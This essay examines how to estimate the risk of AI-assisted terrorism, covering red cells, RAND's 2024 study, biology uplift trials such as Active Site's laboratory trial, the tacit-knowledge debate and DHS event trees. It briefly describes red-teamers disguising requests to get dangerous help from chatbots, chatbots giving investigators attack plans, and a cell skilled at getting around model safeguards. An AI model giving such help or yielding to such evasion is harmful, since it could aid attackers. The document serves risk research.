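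The FAA's red team was testing whether screeners enforced the rules. Better screening might have helped prevent the September 11 attacks, but the hijackers seem to have relied mainly on small knives that the rules allowed on board. They also benefited because airline crews had been trained to cooperate with hijackers, on the assumption that hijackers wanted to land and negotiate. To find that weakness, somebody would have had to question the assumption, which is a job for alternative analysis.

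The meaning of a high success rate also depends on who the testers are. Zenko says that professionals who break into buildings and computer networks for a living never fail. If so, the owner learns very little from one more break-in about the risk from an ordinary burglar. The owner learns more from how the testers got in and whether the same method still works after the repairs.

Adversarial testing of AI models is similar to red-cell analysis. Testers try to get a model to give dangerous help, often by disguising the request, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. Governments now run such tests too. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. The plans included mass-casualty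 bombings and attacks on the electrical grid.

Four leading chatbots failed in this way, which is a serious result for their safeguards but doesn't measure uplift. A terrorist group may have members who know more about bombings than the investigators do, and a viable plan would add little to what such a group already has.

### Exercises that designed or built something

A group that does part of an attacker's work provides stronger evidence than one that writes about it. Two American government exercises are the best-known examples.

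The Nth Country Experiment, run from 1964 to 1967 at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tested whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could design a credible nuclear weapon from public information. Three young physicists with recent doctorates took part, though not all at the same time, and produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. People usually infer that secrecy about design would do little to stop a country with a few good physicists. The experiment did not test whether such a country could get the materials or build the weapon.

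In Project Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency tested in 1999 and 2000 whether a small team could, without attracting attention, use commercially available equipment to build a plant capable of making a biological weapon. The team built a small plant and used it to produce a harmless substitute. The project's supporters inferred that a terrorist group could do the same. Reporters for *The New York Times* revealed the project a week before the September 11 attacks.

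These exercises settle whether something can be done at all, but they provide much less evidence of how often it would succeed. If only one in twenty teams like the one in Project Bacchus could have built the plant, the first team to try would still have had a 5 percent chance of success, so a single success is compatible with a low success rate as well as a high one. In a real case, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, failed in its attempts at biological weapons despite having plenty of money and some trained scientists.

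Neither exercise had a control group, so it is also hard to say why the teams succeeded. The Livermore physicists may have succeeded because the public literature was so informative, because they were unusually talented, or because the laboratory's staff answered questions about tests the physicists couldn't run. A second team with the same literature and less training would have helped separate the first two explanations. The members of Project Bacchus had government money and no reason to fear arrest, and nobody compared them with a team that lacked those advantages.

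The same gap would make such an exercise nearly useless for measuring uplift. If three physicists today designed something dangerous using an AI model, the Nth Country result suggests they might have done it without the model.

### RAND's 2024 study of AI and biological attack planning

RAND tried to fill this gap by adding a control group to a red-team exercise. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked whether the AI models available in the summer of 2023 helped people to plan a biological attack. They wrote four short scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, and assigned three teams to each. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two AI models.

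The study included 15 cells, but its main comparison uses only the 12 "red" cells, which had three people each. Eight of these had AI access and four did not. The researchers added three other cells, all of which had AI access and worked on the same scenario. Two were "crimson" cells, which had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and one was a "black" cell, which was skilled at getting around the safeguards of AI models.

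Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts then judged the written plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans privately, met to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored them again. Because an attack needs both its biology and its operations to work, the researchers combined each plan's scores for the two using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with two 3s gets 3.

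The cells without AI averaged 3.52 points and those with it averaged 3.30, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the 15 plans was satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few cells, the study could detect only differences of about one point or more. Their figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. The study therefore can't rule out an improvement of 0.8 on a score of 3.5, which would not be trivial. The researchers thought they would need a sample ten times larger to detect a difference as small as the one they observed.

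A single unusual cell could also affect the result. One of the four cells without AI used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, and got the lowest score of the four. Leaving out that scenario widens the gap in favour of the cells without AI from 0.22 to 0.56.

The extra cells' results suggest that the choice of people mattered more than access to AI. The crimson cells came last and third from last. The black cell had the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed its success to careful reading of academic papers rather than skill with AI models. Only four judges scored its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the black cell below the best red cell, which scored 5.11.

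One cell shows why an adversarial test can't replace a comparison like this. Its members said they had gotten the information they needed from their AI model, but their plan scored the lowest of the 12. An adversarial test would have correctly counted the model's answers as a safeguard failure, even though they didn't lead to a good plan.

The safeguards also make the null result harder to interpret. One of the models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The study therefore measured only how much help the models gave with their safeguards on. It also covered only planning, so it does not show whether AI helps with laboratory work.

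Walsh (2024) argued soon afterwards that this study and another recent experiment were so limited that policymakers should use them to shape further research and not treat them as conclusive. The models tested in the RAND study are now more than three years old. RAND has since published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) are much more worried. They argue that safety assessments have relied too much on the idea that attackers will fail because they lack tacit knowledge. Part of their evidence is the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a bomb. Like Project Bacchus, this case shows that somebody could succeed, but not how many people tried something similar and gave up. Larger randomized trials are better evidence on that point.

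### Why vivid scenarios mislead

The case against using red-cell scenarios as forecasts has three premises.

1. A convincing scenario shows, at most, that something is possible.
2. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged.
3. Readers often judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely.

People who estimate a risk by reading a scenario will therefore tend to overestimate it, and a better-written scenario will mislead them more.

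The first premise includes "at most" because a scenario can be convincing and still be impossible. RAND's cells worked on their plans for weeks, and the judges found serious problems in every plan. Most people who write scenarios never submit them to judges with that expertise.

The second premise is that the chance of two things both happening can't be higher than the chance of the first alone, because it equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a major biological attack in the next decade, a 30 percent chance that the attacker in such a case would use a freely downloadable AI model, and a 25 percent chance that an attacker using one would choose a capital city. The chance of all three is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.15 percent.

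Psychologists call the mistake in the third premise the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named it, demonstrated it on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The first group's average answer was 0.14 percent, and the second group's was 0.47 percent. The second group gave the higher probability even though an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could come about. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

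Terrorism seems to have the same effect. Eric Johnson and colleagues found in 1993 that people would pay about $14 on average for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism, but only about $12 for insurance that covered death from any cause, including terrorism.

People make the mistake less often when they estimate how many people fit a description. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the error rate fell from 65 percent to 25 percent when the question was how many of 100 people fitted each description. This remedy is hard to apply to a first AI-assisted biological attack because readers have no set of similar cases to picture.

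Defenders of red cells can accept all of this and reply that red cells were never meant to estimate odds. Mouton and colleagues say they wanted to explore a broad range of possible futures, not to predict the right one. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main weakness of AI risk analysis is that analysts have not thought of many of the possible catastrophes, and nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of. They call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

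Experimental evidence supports this reply. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed whole categories of causes from the diagram, people raised the probability of "all other problems" far too little. Analysts who have never read a scenario about a type of attack may neglect it in the same way. A scenario can then improve their estimate of the whole category, even while they overrate the particular story.

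A category of attack can deserve attention even if each scenario in it is improbable. If an attack could happen in 40 distinct ways, each with a 0.05 percent chance, the total chance is about 2 percent. An official who reads the 40 scenarios one at a time and correctly rejects each as far-fetched could conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

The reply is a good defence of what red cells produce, but not of how people use it. Someone still has to estimate a scenario's probability afterwards, preferably someone who didn't write it. Carpenter and colleagues propose making this a separate step. The CIA's special stamp helps keep scenarios separate from estimates inside the government, but a scenario that reaches the public has no such stamp and can cause alarm out of proportion to its probability.

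### A premortem with predictions

Authors can also make a scenario easier to check by adding falsifiable predictions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026 and co-written by the computer scientist Stephen Casper, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack that uses cyber, biological or chemical means.

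The term "major attack" had to be defined first. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that it means terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. Numerical thresholds prevent later arguments about whether an attack was big enough to count, but people could still argue about whether it was "AI-enabled", as in the Delhi bombing, where the main accused had allegedly used both ChatGPT and YouTube.

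The predictions describe what the first major attack will be like if it happens. Twenty years without one would neither support nor refute them, so they can't substitute for a forecast that gives a date and a probability. Their advantage is that they were made in advance, because after an attack many people will feel that its causes had been obvious. The senators who investigated the Christmas Day plot acknowledged such hindsight in themselves.

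The restriction to cyber, biological and chemical attacks leaves out the serious possibility of a conventional attack planned with AI. Juelich, who co-wrote the premortem, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said that they had begun using AI years ago. A group like that could kill more than 50 people with a conventional bomb and some help from a chatbot. That might well be the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack in the ordinary sense of the term, but it would not count for or against predictions about cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

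Casper also expects that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which people can use only through its owner. Only an attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this prediction. People might never agree that such an attack had happened, because any model that has just helped to kill 50 people will look poorly safeguarded. An outside body could prevent this by publishing ratings of the safeguards on each leading model before any attack. An attack that used a closed model with a top rating would then clearly count against the prediction.

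## Controlled uplift trials in biology

Measuring how much AI contributed to a red cell's success requires a control group. In an uplift trial, the control group's success rate estimates how often the AI group would have succeeded without AI. Subtracting it from the AI group's rate gives U, the change due to AI in the misuse forecast.

Suppose eight of 20 people with a chatbot finish a laboratory task. That result would sound much less alarming if seven of 20 people with only a search engine also finished it.

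A trial's result also depends on what the control group can use. Most trials compare AI plus the internet with the internet alone. An internet-only control group is harder to arrange than it used to be, because search engines now show AI answers that researchers have to block.

Biology trials have measured at least three things. Some test knowledge with questions that have right answers. Some test planning by having experts grade written plans, as RAND's 2024 study did. A few test laboratory skill by having people work in a laboratory and checking what they make. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) calls an improvement in laboratory skill "real uplift", because an untrained person who can describe an experiment may still be far from able to do it.

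### Active Site's laboratory trial

From June to August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 volunteers had at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and about half studied a biological science, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology.

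The trial had five tasks. As a warm-up, volunteers measured very small volumes of liquid with a pipette. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble plasmids from pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. An extra task was to measure an amount of RNA. The core tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but volunteers did them separately and with safe materials.

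The 153 volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone took a four-hour class in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

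The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped to fund the trial. But the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, which left them little room to choose a convenient one. They did lower the threshold for success in virus production after the trial ended, though before they knew which group each participant had been in.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
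|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Plasmid assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome and better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), which means if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 6 percent of the time.

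Among the 128 volunteers who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 63 percent of the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks this way without adjusting for the number of tests, and four tests at the 5 percent level have almost a one in five chance of producing at least one false positive. People who keep attending may also differ from those who give up. The evidence for uplift is still strongest in cell culture, because the whole AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

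Partial progress also favored the AI group. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of plasmid assembly. These 21 results aren't independent evidence, though, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial. The model also uses results from the easier tasks to estimate the effect on the harder ones, so if AI helps people to pipette and grow cells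 but not to assemble DNA, it will overestimate the benefit for the harder tasks.

### What the trial cannot rule out

In the AI group, 5.2 percent of volunteers finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the control group. These results do not prove that AI made no difference, because so few volunteers finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The confidence intervals show how much is uncertain. The estimated effect on the main outcome is a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 9.9 to a rise of 6.9. A rise of 6.9 would take the internet group's rate from 6.6 percent to 13.5 percent, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the chance of success. As a ratio, the estimate is 0.79 and the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The pooled estimate's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.)

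The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, a gain of nearly 22 percentage points. The result is incompatible with a gain close to that size. It also surprised most of the people whose predictions Parry, Williams and colleagues collected for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

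Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people for 90 percent power under their assumptions, but success was much rarer than they expected. They later calculated that the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. If AI had this effect, a trial of this size would miss it nearly two times in three. The trial had 73 percent power to detect a tripling of the odds.

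A larger trial would help, but it would need many more people. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with the same kind of test, researchers would need about 350 people in each group. They would need about 2,500 in each to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent, which may be more realistic for a real attack. Luca Righetti, a co-author of Active Site's trial, wrote in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million with 153 people. He thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

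Researchers can instead choose an easier task so that more people succeed, but the results are then weaker evidence about whether people could make a weapon. If the task is so easy that nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, AI can barely raise the success rate.

### Los Alamos, computer-based tasks and expert plans

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory encountered the second problem in a pilot study with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. They had to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein, which normally takes about three days. Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

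With groups this small, a result at least as favourable to AI would occur about a quarter of the time even if AI had no effect. The gap also shrank when participants could try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues report totals of four with AI and three without after two attempts, but their description of the second attempts implies only two without. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which makes the final totals hard to interpret.

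The team concluded that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. Its observations support part of this conclusion. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button, which a success rate wouldn't have revealed. But a government that wants to know whether AI has doubled the number of people who could succeed still needs a large sample, and random assignment deals with differences in aptitude if the groups are big enough.

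Tasks on a computer are cheaper to test, and AI has produced much larger gains on them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is still a very large effect.

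Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 28 percent and the experts 22 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they were not performing at their best.

AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, a long virology problem on which the control group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent. Everyone had received the scientific paper behind the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, some of the uplift elsewhere came from helping people find information, and an attacker who already had the key papers would benefit less from AI.

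Developers have also tested trained biologists, mostly on written plans. OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4 found small gains that were not statistically significant, but that model is now obsolete. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did about twice as well with the model as with the internet alone on a protocol for reconstructing a virus.

Anthropic reported another gain in 2026 in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. A few dozen PhD-level biologists took part in its trials of virology and planning for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

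A rise from 0.37 to 0.64 is a rise in the share of points a plan earns, not in its chance of working. If a plan needs every part to be right, one with 64 percent of the points may fail just as surely as one with 37 percent. The score is still useful as a warning, because a plan with fewer mistakes is easier to repair.

Researchers also test newer models without human users. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. A higher score makes uplift more plausible but doesn't measure it, because the benchmark doesn't compare people doing the same work with and without the agent.

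### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Date of models | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Completed three laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Late 2024 | Completed one laboratory procedure on the first attempt | 60% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | Over 17% | About 5% |
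| Mythos Preview system card | PhD-level biologists | Up to early 2026 | Score on written work | 0.64 | 0.37 |

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues, and the difference in tasks is a better explanation than progress in AI. Both trials gave novices models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so AI progress can't be the reason. On a computer, a novice can submit the model's answer almost unchanged, but in a laboratory, the novice has to turn the answer into movements, notice when something looks wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to diagnose it.

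Volunteers in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn some techniques best by watching someone do them. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while the people without AI became more confident that the models would have helped.

Results can also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it the right context or asking it to check its answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment can be more useful than a novice's description. But neither uploading more pictures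 nor using the models more predicted success at cell culture, so more practice with AI might not have changed the result much.

The choice of measure can change a trial's conclusion. In Active Site's trial, the AI group was behind on the core tasks as a whole but ahead at 21 of 22 steps. The result for the core tasks as a whole matters most for judging whether an attacker would end up with a virus. The step-level results are more sensitive and could give an earlier warning that AI is beginning to help.

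The effect of skill is harder to separate from the other explanations, because the trials with experts used different tasks and often later models. Hong and colleagues think experts may gain more because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. A trial that gave novices and experts the same task and models would test this directly.

The models' age mainly limits how well the trials' results apply to the present. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial, according to METR, and the ones its volunteers started with are now more than a year and a half old. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is too short for a trial like this. Righetti suggests running one about every six months and using it to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. He adds that this works only if a developer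 can tighten safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded a model.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Long before these trials, some scholars of weapons programmes doubted that better information would make biological weapons much easier to build. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo struggled less to get materials and documents than to use them, because much of the necessary skill belonged to experienced people and to teams that had worked together. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had written protocols, but by her account they still needed years of work and help from specialists.

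Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, reached a similar view from cases including the 2002 laboratory synthesis of poliovirus. She found that the scientists had relied on practical skills that the publication did not convey, although many people had taken the experiment as a sign that anyone with the published method could make a virus. Vogel later served on the advisory board of Active Site's trial.

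If Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, AI could greatly improve what people know without much improving what they can do. The gap between the results of the computer-based study and the laboratory trial is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because some of the laboratory failures were not caused by a lack of manual skill.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks with RAND. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examines plasmid assembly, in which volunteers had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing any laboratory work. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so it seemed that nearly everyone had known what to do but most had lacked the skill to do it.

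But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that 27 of the 60 used the wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41 percent) did. The models had often given bad advice on choosing the combination, which is a computing problem and needs no manual skill.

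This shows that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, but it was probably still one of them, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable design failed. Their 41 percent success rate may also be too high an estimate for novices in general, because people who chose the right design may have been more careful or able than the rest. In the internet group, 18 percent completed the whole task without any AI advice.

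Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely for plasmid assembly, where correcting the advice would give up to 31 more people a chance to succeed, but is less clear for virus production.

SecureBio has also challenged the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier directly. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026, argue that the term covers skills that have little in common:

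- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the steady hand that pipetting takes.
- Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group whose members have learned to work together.

Jia and colleagues estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, so biosecurity experts are mistaken to rely on inexperience as a defence.

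American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills. They are weaker evidence about someone working alone, because most of those students had teachers, equipment and colleagues to ask.

Active Site's internet group is better evidence on that point because its members had no teacher. More than half of them succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be harder because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. That result supports SecureBio's view. But only 12 percent produced the virus and 7 percent completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory that others had built and stocked. Eight weeks may have been too short, since Jia and colleagues allow months for some of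 the skills involved.

The dispute is therefore about which skills a dangerous attack requires. Jia and colleagues consider the simplest route, while Ouagrham-Gormley studied organisations that were trying to make weapons, often on a large scale. Both could be right about their own cases. SecureBio's argument depends most on the premise that basic skills are enough for serious harm. That premise is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because a detailed public defence of it would be dangerous.

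Zhang and colleagues, citing Ouagrham-Gormley, suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support this only for expertise that people can use at a computer, because none of their tasks required manual or communal skill.

### Novices or trained biologists?

Much of the argument about tacit knowledge applies less to people who already have laboratory training. A biology graduate may have the basic skills and lack only the judgement to solve an unfamiliar problem. If AI can supply that judgement, trials with novices will miss its effect on trained people.

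The main reason to study novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 100 million adults with no training and 500,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. The expected number of willing attackers is then 100 novices and 0.5 biologists. If AI adds 0.01 percentage points to each novice's chance of success, it adds 0.01 expected successful attacks. To add as many through the biologists, AI would have to raise their chance of success by 2 percentage points, or 200 times as much.

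A gap of that size is possible, because a novice's chance may be so close to zero that a large multiple of it is still tiny. A novice whose chance rises from one in a million to ten in a million gains much less than a biologist whose chance rises from 5 to 7 percent. Ratios such as 1.42 or 4.16 don't show this difference, so a forecaster should convert them to percentage points before comparing groups. The answer also depends on whether biologists are as likely as other people to attempt an attack.

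Trained biologists are better subjects than novices for early warning. They are better at telling when a model's advice is wrong, so AI will probably help them with a difficult task before it helps a novice finish the same task. Lentzos's view that AI amplifies existing expertise would also predict this. A developer that waits for novices to succeed could get the warning several model generations late.

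Experts are harder to study because one may have three years of experience and another twenty, and in a small trial such differences can hide the effect of AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, so that each expert serves as their own control. The tasks need to be equally hard, and what people learn from one must not help them much with the next. Zhang and colleagues did something like this with ten of their novices, who alternated between working with and without AI.

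METR adds that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and that new research needs closer oversight because its results could be dangerous. Those are good reasons to begin with novices, as Active Site did. But a laboratory trial with trained biologists is now more urgent, because biologists made gains in developers' planning trials and Anthropic has doubts about whether its current models could help sophisticated users.

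### The link that a trial measures

In the misuse forecast, a laboratory trial measures part of S, the chance that an attempt would work without AI, and part of U, the amount that AI adds. It can't measure the number of willing actors (N), the chance that somebody stops them (D) or the harm they would do (H). It measures only part of S and U because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks. A real attacker would also have to produce enough of a pathogen and spread it.

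These omissions make the trial's success rates higher than an attacker's would be. Other features of the trial make them lower. The volunteers had 156 hours, could not ask anyone for help, and worked for hourly pay and a bonus. A determined attacker could take two years, post questions on a forum or recruit a friend with a biology degree. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so forecasters should not use the 5.2 or 6.6 percent figures without adjustment.

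People had disagreed widely about what novices could do with only the internet, and Righetti thinks one of the trial's main benefits was that the control group's results settled some of that disagreement. Those results also matter for estimating the risk AI adds. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, the increase is 40% of the chance without AI, so it is small when that chance is small.

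The trial may also provide slight evidence about A, the number of attempts. Volunteers with AI were more likely to start tasks, and they requested their first materials for plasmid assembly sooner, though they were no better at requesting the right ones. If AI has the same effect on people who want to cause harm, some who would have given up at the reading stage may make an attempt.

Multiplying these success rates to estimate the chance of completing a longer chain of steps can also be misleading, because it treats the tasks as unrelated. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing all the core tasks as the product of the chances for each one. For the internet group, multiplying 55, 18 and 12 percent gives about 1.2 percent, less than a fifth of the 6.6 percent who completed all three. The product is too low because nobody could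 start producing the virus without first succeeding at cell culture, and people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others.

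## Event trees and attackers who adapt

An event tree is a way to multiply the chances of successive tasks without treating them as unrelated. It splits an attack into steps, and the probability of each step is conditional on the steps before it:

probability of a path = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a group has a 40 percent chance of getting the materials for a weapon (the numbers here are invented). If it gets them, it has a 10 percent chance of making a weapon that works, and if it does that, it has a 50 percent chance of avoiding the police. The chance that all three happen is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 percent. Analysts multiply this by the harm the attack would cause, do the same for every other path to an attack, and add up the results.

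Small errors also multiply. If experts rate each of ten steps 10 percent too high, the result is 2.6 times too high.

Engineers have long used event trees to study accidents in nuclear reactors. Unlike a valve failure, a terrorist attack happens at a time and place that someone chose, and most of the argument about using event trees for terrorism comes from this difference.

### The 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

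In 2004 the White House ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on biodefence. The first, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by risk using an event tree with 17 stages. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, 12 of the stages were decisions by the terrorists, such as what kind of target to attack. The other five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack.

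DHS analysed each agent like this:

1. Analysts assumed that the terrorists had chosen the agent.
2. For every other outcome in the tree, they drew a probability from a range that experts had given.
3. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the result with an estimate of deaths.
4. They repeated the calculation 500 times with different draws, to show how uncertain the answer was.
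5. They weighted the agent's results by the probability that terrorists would choose it.

In theory the tree had more than a billion paths. Many ended early, for example because the terrorists failed to make the weapon, but the largest tree for a single agent still had 192,928 scenarios.

### The review and the department's reply

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, told DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

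The committee's main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' choices as chance events. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist might move to another city because the first one has reinforced its buildings. The committee thought the probability of each choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would start from what terrorists want and can do, and work out which attack they would choose against a given set of defences.

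In a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of the committee's members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) further argued that experts using the method before September 11 would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these would have produced a tiny number, making the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing because any exact scenario should have a small probability, and an event tree adds up a very large number of scenarios. The better criticism is that the probabilities stay the same when the defences change.

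The committee also found the model needlessly complex. DHS had asked experts for a range of values for each probability, although the average of each range would have given the same expected number of deaths. Its model of how diseases spread needed data that didn't exist. One stage covered repeated attacks, but the committee thought every number in the tree would be out of date after the first attack.

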